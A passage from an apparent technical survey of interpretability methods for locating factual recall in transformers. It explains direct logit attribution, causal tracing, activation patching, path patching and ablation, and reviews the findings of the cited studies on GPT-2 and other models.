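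A feed-forward sublayer's term splits into neurons. If neuron i has activation z(i) and outgoing vector v(i), it contributes

z(i) × (u · v(i)) / s

A very active neuron contributes nothing if its vector is at right angles to u. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) therefore ranks neurons by contribution rather than activation. In one of its examples, OPT-125M has to complete the year in which a war that began in 1732 ended, and the feed-forward sublayer in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32.

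Splitting a term more finely can also show that parts of it cancel each other. In one case from He et al., the final layer contributed only +0.7 logits. Features in that layer related to verifying and checking contributed +3.5, but other features, including some for "assume" and similar verbs, offset most of this.

### Feed-forward sublayers as keys and values

Earlier work had compared feed-forward sublayers to key-value memories. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined what the keys and values of a trained model contain. The model had 16 layers, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and was trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers sampled ten neurons from each layer, retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that at least three of those passages shared.

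The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". Higher layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as passages about television shows.

To study the values, they decoded each neuron's outgoing vector with the unembedding and compared its top token with the word that followed the neuron's most activating passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate then rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Even in the upper layers, the large majority of neurons showed no match. One of the clearest cases was a neuron in layer 15 whose vector decodes to "each". That word came next in 68% of the neuron's top 50 passages, including one about bees and wasps that "resemble each" other.

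Single neurons rarely determined a sublayer's output. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In every layer, the top token of the combined output matched no individual neuron's top token in at least about 68% of cases. This makes it unlikely that a model usually stores "Seattle" in one neuron that fires for the Space Needle.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the values represent broader concepts. Annotators examined the 30 tokens that each sampled vector favoured most. In the 16-layer model, 55.1% of these tokens belonged to a recognisable concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 vector favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". The random-vector results show how easily people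 find patterns in lists of words, and the 2020 study did not compare its results with random vectors.

The 2022 study also examined how a token reaches first place in the ranking, by scoring the leading tokens using the ten strongest neurons in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2. When a feed-forward sublayer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place for good, the highest score from any of these neurons averaged 8.5 and the lowest −4.9. When a leading token lost first place, the highest score averaged 4.0 and the lowest −3.6, with a mean close to zero. Tokens therefore seemed to lose first place because neurons promoted other tokens rather than pushing the leader down. This went against a conjecture in the 2020 paper that feed-forward sublayers might veto the leading candidate.

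An intervention supported this interpretation of the vectors. The researchers picked ten neurons whose vectors favoured words such as "safe" and "thank" and held their activations at a high value. This reduced the share of toxic continuations from 58.5% to 30.8%, but made the model somewhat worse at predicting text in general.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into interpretable parts, and finds only a small gap in interpretability. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies direct logit attribution to prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. The feed-forward sublayers in every late layer raised that word's logit, whether or not the model used the word.

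Feed-forward sublayers can also suppress words. The 2022 study found strong negative scores in the last few layers, and Tufanov and colleagues found neurons in layer 5 of OPT-125M that suppress the input token. In the gated sublayers of newer models, a neuron's coefficient can also be strongly negative, and the neuron then lowers the scores of the words its vector favours. Neither of the original studies tested factual recall. They show that feed-forward sublayers respond to patterns and favour related words, which is compatible with storing facts but does not establish it.

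### Testing the frozen normalisation

In the toy model, if we subtract the layer 1 attention output from the final stream and recompute the normalisation, the stream becomes (3, 1), its root mean square falls from 5 to 2.24, and the logit difference falls from 2.6 to 2.24. The subtraction lowers the logit difference by less than 0.4, although the attribution was 1.6. This is because the output (4, 0) points in nearly the same direction as the whole stream, so it mainly makes the stream longer, and the normalisation cancels changes in length.

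In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 small. They compared each attention head's attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream. Across 1,000 passages, the average error was 49% of the average effect.

They also produced versions of GPT-2 without the problem by replacing the changing scale in each normalisation step with a constant, one step at a time, and training the model briefly after each replacement. The error fell to zero, as the algebra requires, and the models' predictions became only slightly worse on most text. The altered models are useful for checking a method, but they may not recall a fact in the same way as the originals.

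An average error of 49% does not necessarily disqualify attribution, because the average covers all heads, including many with little effect. It does not measure how often attribution picks the wrong head as the most important. The test also used single logits and did not cover feed-forward sublayers.

Some researchers freeze the scale on purpose. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that when we remove one component, the normalisation amplifies all the others, a form of self-repair that makes the removed component look less important than it was. On that view, the 1.6 in the toy example measures what the head wrote, and the smaller number measures what the model would lose without it.

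However, freezing the scale hides components that work by changing it. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Each has a large outgoing vector that affects all logits about equally, so it contributes almost nothing to any logit difference. Such a neuron can still make the model less certain, because lengthening the stream causes normalisation to shrink every logit difference. Replacing the neurons' activations with their averages made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

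### Erasure

A sublayer's contribution counts everything it wrote, including anything that a later sublayer removed. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in gelu-4l, a small model with four layers. They followed the output of one attention head in the first layer, L0H2, using the projection ratio

PR(a, b) = a · b / |b|²

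This ratio gives the proportion of the vector b that is present in a. With b as the head's output and a as the residual stream, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote and stayed there until the third layer's attention sublayer, where it fell almost to 0. Six of that sublayer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed 90.7% of the earlier head's output in the median case.

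The six erasing heads were responding to L0H2's output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the heads' value inputs, 91% of it remained in the stream after that sublayer, compared with 12% in a normal run. The contributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads to the logit difference were also strongly negatively correlated (r = −0.70).

They then looked for prompts on which attribution would mislead, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Direct logit attribution credits L0H2 with raising the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". But the head's attributed contribution stayed the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, across 300 random texts. The head raises "bottom" relative to "top" whatever the prompt, and later heads remove most of what it writes. The same replacement sharply changed the contributions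 of four other heads that attribution had ranked highly.

In the toy model, if we delete the layer 1 attention output and the layer 2 sublayer then has nothing to erase, the final stream is (5, 1) and the logit difference is about 2.5. The layer 1 attention output has an attribution of 1.6, but its total effect is 0.1 because of erasure and normalisation.

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and chose words that matched its output, so their examples do not show how common the problem is. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which cancels constant preferences, and checking the results with activation patching. Studies of newer models also combine attribution with intervention. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) used logit contributions in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models to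 find late heads that favoured a wrong rule after one misleading example. Removing a few heads, including some of these, improved performance by more than 10%.

### Sublayers that act only through others

Direct logit attribution does not count the effect a sublayer's output has through later sublayers. It therefore misses the contribution of every output at the subject position, since those outputs can affect the answer's score only through later sublayers. Even when late attention makes a large contribution, an earlier feed-forward sublayer may have retrieved the fact.

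Scores for early sublayers at the answer position can be too low, partly because a later layer may have to convert their output into the coordinates used for scoring. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a tuned lens to reduce this bias against early heads. The lens approximates the average effect of the later layers, so the scores no longer measure only direct effects.

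We can also follow the calculation back through a head that copies the city from "Needle" to "downtown". What the head reads is a normalised sum of earlier outputs. If we fix the attention weight α and the scale s′ of the normalisation at the head's input, layer 17 contributes

α × (u · W_OV m(17)) / (s × s′)

through this head, where m(17) is the layer's feed-forward output at "Needle" and W_OV combines the head's value and output matrices. This covers only the path that runs straight from layer 17 to the head. The same output also passes through the feed-forward sublayers in between, whose nonlinear functions stop us from splitting their input into separate effects.

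Freezing those functions too makes the split possible. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, fixed the normalisation scales, the attention weights and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. The remaining calculation is linear, and in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models it reproduced the final state with a relative error of about one in a million. But the resulting matrices are computed for one input and do not reproduce the model's behaviour on others, even nearby ones. An exact decomposition for the Space Needle prompt therefore may not predict what happens if we change the prompt's subject.

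### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic avoid the nonlinear functions by replacing the feed-forward sublayers with a more interpretable substitute, a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of units called features, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The features are trained to reproduce the original outputs, with a penalty that keeps only a few active at a time. The researchers trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

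For the 18-layer model, the substitute gave the same top token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, researchers add the missing part of each output as an error term and freeze the attention weights and normalisation scales, so that the corrected substitute matches the original exactly on that prompt.

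The effect of one feature on another is now linear. If a source feature has activation a and the frozen paths to a target feature have total weight w, the connection between them has strength a × w. The strengths of the connections into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. Together, the connections form an attribution graph from the prompt's tokens through the features to the output. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the graph's nodes but only 20% of the behaviour it explains.

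In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each through features that promote that word's first letter. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect the graph leaves out because it holds attention patterns fixed.

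This is a large omission for factual recall. A graph for the Space Needle prompt could trace information about the city from "Needle" to "downtown", but not show why a head at "downtown" attended to "Needle". If the word "downtown" caused the head to attend to place names, the graph would leave out that part of the word's influence. The error terms also have no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't explain what passes through them.

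The graphs are also better suited to finding intermediate concepts than to finding a layer. A cross-layer feature may read at layer 10 and write at layers 11 to 17, so one feature can represent computation that the original model spreads over many sublayers. The substitute may also compute the same output differently from the original model. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects were generally consistent with the predictions, with some deviations. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

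### Jet expansions

*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024), which appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, splits the nonlinear steps without training a substitute. A jet is a Taylor polynomial, which approximates a function near a chosen point, the centre, from its value and derivatives there. When a sublayer reads a sum of earlier outputs, the method expands the sublayer's function around each output separately and takes a weighted average of the results. The remainder is the part of the sublayer's output that this average doesn't capture.

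For example, if f(x) = x² and the input is 1 + 2, the true output is 9. Averaging the function's values at the two centres, 1 and 2, gives (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 and leaves a remainder of 6.5. Including first derivatives gives 5 from the centre 1 and 8 from the centre 2, and their average of 6.5 leaves a remainder of 2.5. Giving all the weight to the second centre reduces the remainder to 1, and including second derivatives removes it.

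In a transformer, the centres are vectors such as the embedding or a head's output. The terms of one expansion can serve as centres for the next, so repeating the step splits the network into separate paths from input to output. One path might run from the embedding through the feed-forward sublayer in layer 5 directly to the unembedding, and we can decode what it contributes. The logit lens is a special case that expands the output step around an intermediate state and keeps only the value at that state.

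The paths and the remainder always add up to the model's output, so the expansion is exact. But the paths alone are informative only if the remainder is small. In the paper's experiments, the paths could give logits very similar to the original model's. The split still depends on the centres, the weights and the number of derivatives, so two researchers could divide the credit for "Seattle" differently, and both divisions would add up to the same logit.

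## Causal tracing: corrupting the subject and restoring states

Causal tracing can measure effects of sublayer outputs at the subject position that direct logit attribution misses. Researchers corrupt the model's information about the subject, restore one internal state from an uncorrupted run, and check how much of the answer's probability returns. Meng and colleagues based the method on causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

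### The three runs

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual, and the researchers save every state.

In the corrupted run, Meng and colleagues add random noise to the embedding of every subject token before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, but the noise hides which landmark the prompt is about, so the model will probably give a wrong answer. They repeat this with ten samples of noise for each prompt.

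The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one chosen layer and position, the researchers overwrite the residual stream with the state saved from the clean run, then let the model compute the rest without further interference. If they restore the state at "Needle" after layer 15, attention heads in later layers can read a clean state there. The state at "Space" remains corrupted, and so does anything that earlier heads already copied from the subject to "downtown".

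If P is the probability of the correct token, the two quantities of interest are

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect is how much of that drop is reversed by restoring one state, so each layer and position has its own indirect effect. If the probability of "Seattle" is 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 40% in the restored run, the total effect is 50 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30. Averaging over many prompts gives the average total effect and the average indirect effect.

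Indirect effects do not add up to the total effect. The states at "Needle" after layers 15 and 16 contain mostly the same information, so restoring either one repairs much of the same damage. An indirect effect can also be negative if restoring a state makes the answer less likely.

### Results on GPT-2 XL

On 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct token from 27.0% to 8.47%, an average total effect of 18.6 points. Two regions had large indirect effects. Meng and colleagues expected the late site, in the last layers at the answer position, because the model computes its prediction from there. The early site, in the middle layers at the last subject token, was a discovery. Its average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, counting from zero, so restoring a single vector recovered almost half of the lost probability.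 The size of this effect is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% at about the same place, which implies an effect of 6.5 points.

A further experiment restored the outputs of ten consecutive feed-forward or attention sublayers, instead of the whole residual stream, to find out which sublayers were responsible. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, with the window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs had a peak effect of only 1.6 points. Attention mattered more at the answer position. Restoring a window of attention outputs centred on layer 32 raised the average probability to 16.5%, an effect of about 8 points.

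The decisive layers and tokens vary from fact to fact, which these averages don't show. When Meng and colleagues picked the best window of feed-forward outputs separately for each prompt, at any layer and position, the restored probability averaged 23.6%, close to the 27.0% of the clean run. For attention it averaged 19.4%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because picking the best of many windows also favours those that scored well by chance.

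The early site also appeared in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though it peaked at different layers. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at the last subject token had more effect than in GPT-2. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention may play a larger part in storing facts in those models, or that models with fewer layers have to gather the parts of a name within one or two layers.

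The early site remained when noise was also added to the token after the subject, so its location is not simply the last token with added noise. It also remained with uniform noise and with noise matched to the distribution of real embeddings, although the effects were smaller. With noise of only one standard deviation, the total effect was too small for indirect effects to stand out. Integrated gradients, a method that estimates importance from derivatives, gave scattered results that did not single out the last subject token or the middle feed-forward sublayers.

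From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward sublayers in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it to the stream at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies this information to the answer position. They conjectured that any of these feed-forward sublayers could store any given fact, and tested the idea further by editing the weights of one of them.

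### Severed paths

A restored state can affect the answer through both attention and feed-forward sublayers. Suppose restoring the clean state at "Needle" after layer 5 brings back the answer "Seattle". Attention heads might carry the relevant information directly from that state to "downtown", or feed-forward sublayers in layers 6 to 20 might first have to use that state to retrieve the city.

To distinguish these cases, Meng and colleagues saved the feed-forward outputs at that position in the corrupted run. They then restored the clean state as before but held those outputs at their corrupted values, so the restored state could not change them. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) calls this severed causal tracing. Any remaining effect must have reached the answer along paths that avoid the feed-forward sublayers at that position.

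When the researchers severed the feed-forward sublayers, states from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing the attention sublayers produced no such contrast. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which a clean state from layer 5 identifies the Space Needle but needs the middle feed-forward sublayers to supply the city, whereas a state from layer 25 already contains what the attention heads will copy. Meng and colleagues place the start of this transition around layer 18.

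This test is stronger evidence for the role of feed-forward sublayers than the restoration results alone, because it shows that restoring the early states had an effect only when these sublayers' outputs could change in response. But the test holds those outputs at their corrupted values instead of removing them, so the sublayers still add vectors computed from a noisy subject. These vectors could push the model towards other answers, which may account for some of the lost effect.

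### What restoring and corrupting show

Researchers can also do the reverse and copy a corrupted state into a clean run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that restoring a clean state tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean state was necessary. The two tests can give different results for the same component.

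Suppose two components, A and B, send signals to a third, C, which produces the answer. If C needs both signals, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in a clean run removes the answer. If C needs only one signal, restoring A brings the answer back, but corrupting A in a clean run changes nothing because B still works. A search that only restores single states can therefore miss every component that works in combination with others, and one that only corrupts them can miss every component that has a backup.

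A low restoration effect is hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. But the output would also stay the same if the restored state held only one of two pieces of information that the model needs.

A high restoration effect can also mislead by hiding the role of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If we corrupt both words, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize", but restoring only the head's output doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. The circuit needs the head in the clean run, but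 restoring the neuron makes up for a corrupted head because the neuron's clean output already reflects the head's contribution.

The same applies to the state at "Needle" after layer 15, which reflects everything that layers 0 to 15 computed in the clean run. Its high indirect effect shows that restoring this state alone in the corrupted run is enough to recover much of the answer's probability, but not that the model stores the fact there. Restoring the clean embeddings of all the subject's tokens would recover the answer completely, because it would undo the corruption, even though those embeddings only identify the landmark and don't contain its location. Since the transition in the severed-path test starts at around layer 18, the layer 15 state may also work partly by identifying the subject to later sublayers that supply the city.

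As Sun and colleagues argue, activation patching shows where information takes effect during a run, which need not be where it came from.

### Noise or a swapped subject

Researchers can also corrupt a prompt by replacing its subject with a different subject instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They restored the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time.

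When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject with noise, they reproduced the clear peak that Meng and colleagues had found at around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped in a different subject. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. The first three layers had large effects under both methods, but Zhang and Nanda disregard these because GPT-2's first feed-forward sublayer strongly affects the output on any task.

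They suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing fact, because it produces embeddings that the model never saw in training. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had identified the attention heads that copy the name to the answer position. On clean prompts, these heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58.

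When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the copying heads attended to "John", which was now the correct answer. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between "Mary" (weight 0.26) and "John" (0.21). They then restored the heads that normally steer the copying heads away from the wrong name. This recovered the whole logit difference between the names after a swap (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise had apparently damaged something else that the copying heads rely on.

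This shows that noise can change how a model works, but not that noise inflated the factual results. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. Noise also doesn't always give the sharper peak. When GPT-J added or subtracted numbers, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times as concentrated as noise did, though the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

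The methods also remove different information. Noise hides everything about the subject, including the fact that it is a landmark. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre keeps that fact and changes only the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a swap between Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that identify the subject as a political leader or the answer as a country. Part of the higher peak under noise could therefore come from restoring general information about the type of subject. If so, the swap is the better test of where the model retrieves the specific fact.

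Researchers can choose what to trace by changing different aspects of the prompt. They can change "city" to "country" in a prompt about where the Colosseum is to look for the components that select the relation, or translate the prompt into Italian to look for the components that represent the language.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping in a similar subject whenever suitable prompts exist, and adding noise when no similar subject has the same number of tokens. The noise level needs careful calibration. Heimersheim and Nanda report that at a level slightly below the one Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves little lost performance to restore.

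### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured effects in probability. With a swapped subject, researchers can instead measure the logit difference between the original answer and the answer to the other prompt, such as "Paris" minus "Kyoto". Zhang and Nanda express the restored share of this difference as

(LD(restored) − LD(corrupted)) / (LD(clean) − LD(corrupted))

A value of 0 means that the restored state had no effect, and 1 means that it recovered the whole difference.

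The choice of measure affects which token looks most important. Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward outputs at every position, added up the effects over all layers, and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token clearly has the largest effect when measured by probability. When measured by logit difference, its lead is small after a swap, and the middle tokens have a larger total effect after noise. The special role of the last subject token in feed-forward processing therefore depends partly on how researchers measure it.

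One reason is that probability does not rise evenly with the logit. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. When the corrupted probability is low, a state that restores much of the logit gets a disproportionately high score, while several states that each restore a little get scores of almost zero. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits are roughly additive.

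Measuring probability can also miss states that work against the right answer. If corruption has reduced the answer's probability to 3%, no restored state can lower it by more than 3 points. In the task with two names, earlier work had found two heads that reduce the logit of the correct name. After a swap, one of them had an effect of −2.2 points, short of the −2.7 that Zhang and Nanda required to count a head as important. Both heads passed their threshold for logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability fell to 0.05%, and measuring probability revealed neither head.

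However, the logit difference can produce false positives. The corrupted model may strongly favour "Kyoto", and a patch that only damages the model would lower the logit of "Kyoto" and look like a partial recovery of "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. Corrupting with noise also provides no natural wrong answer for comparison, so Zhang and Nanda had to use the answer from the paired prompt.

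### One layer or a window

The main figure of 8.7 points comes from restoring one state, but the comparison of feed-forward and attention sublayers comes from restoring their outputs over windows of ten layers, about a fifth of GPT-2 XL. Restoring a whole state has an advantage over restoring a single sublayer's output, because the state contains the sum of all earlier outputs.

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the effect of restoring a window of layers is just the sum of the layers' separate effects. They restored each feed-forward output separately, summed the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the highest sum with the highest effect of restoring the same number of layers together. In the original setting, which corrupts with noise and measures probability, the peak from restoring layers together was 1.40 times the highest sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and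 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at around layer 15.

They suggest two explanations. The layers in a window may together do something that none can do alone, such as greatly boosting the correct token. Alternatively, restoring several layers at once may keep corrupted information from passing through them. If only layer 15 is restored, the feed-forward sublayer in layer 16 still reads a largely corrupted stream, and its output may counteract the repair. Restoring layer 16 as well prevents this. Under the first explanation, the window reveals a real joint effect, but under the second it makes the layers' contribution look larger than it is.

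In both cases, the peak of 6.6 points means only that restoring ten feed-forward sublayers around layer 17 together was enough to repair about a third of the damage. Zhang and Nanda recommend restoring single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small, as they are for GPT-2 XL.

### Path patching

Restoring or corrupting a component's output changes the input of every later component that reads it, so ordinary patching cannot show which of these components passed the effect on. Path patching changes what one component sends to another and leaves the first component's other connections unchanged.

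Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentences with two names. They ran the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They then repeated the first run, but gave a chosen receiver one attention head's output from the second. This output could reach the receiver directly or through feed-forward sublayers, but not through other attention heads. After the receiver, the model continued as usual.

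"Interpretability in the Wild" started with the logits as the receiver and worked backwards. Patching the paths from three heads in layers 9 and 10 to the logits sharply reduced the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", so these heads directly supported the right answer. Making the queries of these heads the receiver then revealed four earlier heads that steer the three heads' attention away from "John". Repeating the process led to a circuit of 26 heads.

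For a factual prompt, the same approach could test whether the feed-forward output of layer 17 at "Needle" reaches "downtown" through a particular head. But researchers would have to treat feed-forward sublayers as separate components. Wang and colleagues counted a path as direct even if it ran through these sublayers. That would hide the sublayers of most interest here.

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot. In the first, component A affects the answer only through component B. In the second, A affects the answer directly, and B receives A's output and strengthens or partly cancels the effect. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, corrupting A or B changes the answer in both arrangements, but the direct path from A to the answer matters only in the second.

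The method can test a whole explanation at once. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. For a network with two sublayers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream, the result is

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. A hypothesis states which paths matter for a behaviour. To test it, researchers feed the original prompt into those paths and a different prompt into all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same. They score it as

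proportion explained = 1 − (average change with only the unimportant paths replaced) / (average change with every path replaced)

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction, a model's tendency, when a word recurs, to repeat what followed it earlier in the text. In a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward sublayers, the simplest version of the standard explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the behaviour. Adding more paths through the first layer raised this to 48.6%. An explanation can therefore name the right components but omit much of how they interact.

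The severed-path test of Meng and colleagues is a coarse version of the same idea, since it blocks every path through one type of sublayer at one position. Testing individual paths is much harder in a large model. A path can pass through or skip each of GPT-2 XL's 96 sublayers, which gives 2⁹⁶ paths at a single position, not counting those that move between tokens.

### Searching for sets of components

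A window groups neighbouring layers, but the components that matter together need not be neighbours. Testing every set of components is infeasible, because the number of sets of a fixed share of the model grows exponentially with the number of components. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, ACL, July 2026) replaces this search with a problem that gradient descent can solve.

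They patch in the opposite direction to Meng and colleagues, by inserting corrupted values into a clean run, so they look for the set that does the most damage. Each component i has a weight m(i) between 0 and 1, and the model uses the mixture

output(i) = (1 − m(i)) × normal output + m(i) × corrupted output

A component with a weight of 0 works normally, and one with a weight of 1 takes its output entirely from the corrupted run. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to increase the damage. A penalty that grows during the search pushes most weights to 0 and discourages values between 0 and 1. The search stops when the number of components with a weight above 0.5 falls to the chosen limit.

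For factual recall, Yan and colleagues used 200 CounterFact prompts with noise on the embeddings. Their components were the individual numbers in the feed-forward sublayers' output vectors, 9,216 in GPT-2 small. They compared their search with ranking components by the damage each does alone, and with the best of 1,000 random sets. The results for GPT-2 small were as follows, with higher scores meaning more damage:

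| Share of components corrupted | Random sets | Ranked one at a time | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5% | 3.9 | 27.5 | 756 |
| Up to 5% | 13.8 | 66.0 | 1,790 |
| Up to 10% | 239 | 108 | 8,376 |
| Up to 15% | 122 | 197 | 21,156 |
| Time in hours | 3.99 | 32.35 | 0.13 |

The gradient search found far more damaging sets than ranking did, in less than a hundredth of the time. At 10%, even the best random set did more damage than the components that ranked highest individually. DistilGPT2, the only other model tested on facts, gave similar results. Tracing components one at a time is therefore a poor way to choose a set, because the effect of corrupting components together can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects.

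The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The paper defines the score for factual recall as the drop in the correct answer's probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the reported scores must be on another scale. The scores support the ranking of the methods, but a score 27 times as high does not mean the model lost 27 times as much factual information.

Yan and colleagues also tested attention heads, using sentences that measure gender bias, and found much smaller gains. In GPT-2 Medium, corrupting 10% of the heads gave a score of 0.203 with the gradient search and 0.191 with individual ranking. A greedy search, which adds the most damaging head at each step, reached 0.208 but took 229 times as long as the gradient search. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B, individual ranking scored higher than the gradient search, at 0.450 against 0.366.

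The most damaging set of components also may not be the one that retrieves the fact, because corrupting components that the model needs for every task would lower the probability of "Seattle" too. In another test of gender bias on GPT-2 Medium, the gradient search chose more components from the first feed-forward sublayer than individual ranking did. Zhang and Nanda disregarded this sublayer because it matters on any task. Measuring the damage to unrelated prompts as well would help to separate components that recall facts from those that the model needs for every task.

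## Ablation: removing a sublayer and measuring the loss

Causal tracing repairs a damaged run by restoring a component. Ablation removes a component from a run that otherwise works and measures how much worse the model does. If LD is the logit difference between "Seattle" and a wrong answer, then

cost of ablation = LD(normal) − LD(ablated)

After the removal, the later layers run as usual on the changed residual stream, so the change in loss is a total effect, which includes everything that reaches the answer through later components. Researchers can remove a sublayer, a head, a neuron or a connection. Attention knockout removes a connection by blocking one position from attending to another.

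### What replaces the missing output

A model can't run with a component's output missing, so researchers must replace that output with another vector. Each choice of vector implies an assumption about what the component outputs when it contributes nothing.

| Method | Replacement | Assumed output of a component that contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Zero |
| Mean | The component's average output over many prompts | The same vector on every prompt |
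| Resample | Its output on another prompt, chosen at random | A typical output unrelated to this prompt |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a matched prompt, such as one with another landmark | The same vector for both prompts |
| Optimal | The constant vector that harms the model least | Whichever constant suits the later layers best |

Suppose a feed-forward sublayer adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, plus a small part that depends on the landmark. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the small one. Later layers may rely on the constant part, so zero ablation can raise the loss a lot even if the sublayer holds no information about the Space Needle.

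Mean ablation can replace a head's output with a value that later layers may never receive in normal use. For example, if a head writes in one direction for American cities and in the opposite direction for European ones, its average output is close to zero. Resampling avoids this by inserting the head's real output from another prompt, but if that prompt is about the Eiffel Tower, the head may now promote "Paris".

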